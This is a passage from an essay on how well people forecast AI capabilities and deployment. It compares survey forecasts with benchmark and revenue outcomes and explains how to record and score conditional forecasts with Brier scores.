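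The closest thing to such a test is an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
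| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters' capability predictions were nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems could explain the low result on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and, according to The Decoder, found that about a sixth of its problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A score of 88% may therefore have been close to impossible without knowing the answers in advance.

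Revenue, the one question about deployment, was almost double the forecast, so the error went against the common view. An outdated starting point partly explains the error. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. If forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The old figure may therefore account for half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

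The survey can't settle the question by itself. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they are closer to one or two observations than to five. Revenue is only one measure of deployment, and a few heavy users can raise it without much wider use. The forecasters weren't typical either. The AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. One might expect such people to overestimate AI companies' revenue, which makes their low forecast more surprising.

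Individual cases can support almost any pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews forecasts made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. Both errors fit the common view. But *2025 in AI predictions* lists capability forecasts that were much too high, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecast on the list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year.

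People also remember some errors better than others. Suppose 50 of 100 deployment forecasts were too high and 50 were too low. If journalists still mention 20 of the high ones, because a profession was supposed to disappear and didn't, but only five of the low ones, 80% of the well-known cases will be overestimates. Hinton's remark and the early dates for driverless cars are famous largely because they were wrong. Capability forecasts have the opposite problem. We hear most about benchmarks on which progress was fast, because developers work hard on popular benchmarks and researchers may lose interest in one on which nothing happens.

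Superforecasters and experts from a wide range of fields have repeatedly underestimated AI scores on capability benchmarks. Forecasts from people who work on AI forecasting, or who expect human-level AI soon, have been closer, though sometimes too high. Forecasters correcting for past errors should therefore look at the record of people who think as they do.

The evidence that people overestimate deployment is weaker and depends on what they forecast. They have overestimated how much AI would replace workers such as radiologists and drivers, but underestimated how much customers would pay for it. These results are compatible if firms buy a lot of AI to help employees they still need. Overestimating deployment may not be specific to AI. In the 2022 tournament, climate experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01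 million.

### Forecasts that can't be scored yet

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They are discussing human-level AI, but the problem is at least as bad for deployment, because adoption takes longer and fewer people measure it. Waiting will help with only some forecasts.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. Suppose a forecaster expects software to match qualified accountants by 2028, or by 2031 if governments cap training compute. If no government does, nobody can check the 2031 estimate. She could protect any forecast from being proved wrong by attaching an unlikely condition to it. To prevent this, she should also give a probability for the condition, which people can score whether or not the condition is met.

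Even when the condition is met, the result is weak evidence of the condition's effect. Because fast progress makes a cap more likely, software might pass the test in 2029 despite a cap that delayed it by two years. A good score on the conditional forecast shows that the forecaster predicted the date well under those circumstances, but not that she was right about the difference the cap made.

Forecasts for 2040 or 2050 can't be checked yet, and short-term accuracy is a poor substitute. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so we can't use it to decide whose views about 2100 to trust.

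### Recording a forecast

Small differences in wording can make a forecast hard to interpret. The LEAP survey asked its panel of experts what percentage of them would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* says that the organizers first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected the text. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% to the survey's question even though they put the probability of rapid progress close to zero.

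A forecast can depend as much on the rules for settling the question as on its subject. Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 40% chance by 2030. He had read the prize institute's rules, which require a proof to have been published for at least two years. A low probability for 2027 would therefore not be evidence about AI's mathematical ability. A second forecast, for the date of the proof itself, would track capability more directly.

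People may also disagree afterwards about how to measure whether a forecast came true. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites a podcast in which Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, which would make Cowen right. Dominus questions what the scores behind such comparisons measure, and there would be less room for dispute if Silver and Cowen had named a test.

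*What will be a model's highest score* (2026), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, avoids most of these problems. It asks for the best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. It specifies which column of which web page will settle the answer, and when: 5 p.m. Eastern on December 18, 2026. It also gives the best score when the question was written, 38.3%.

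Deployment questions need a backup source too, because surveys often stop or change their wording. For its question on how many adults use AI for companionship every day, the panel will use public polls from the previous 12 months. If there are none, the organizers will survey at least 1,000 adults themselves.

The forecaster who studies German tax software could record her forecasts as five separate probabilities. The table shows their scores for an invented outcome in which software matches accountants in 2030, but only a fifth of small firms rely on it by 2036.

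| Recorded forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches accountants by the end of 2028 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| It does so by the end of 2031 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Half of firms rely on it by 2036, if it matches accountants by 2028 | 60% | Condition not met | None |
| The same, if it matches them in 2029–2031 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| The same, if it takes longer | 5% | Condition not met | None |

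She can score the first row at the start of 2029, seven years before she learns the adoption result, and revise her view of later AI systems accordingly. If she had recorded only the combined chance of 41.5%, she would have had to wait until 2036 for a single score of 0.17, and she couldn't have determined from it whether to change her capability forecast or her adoption forecast.
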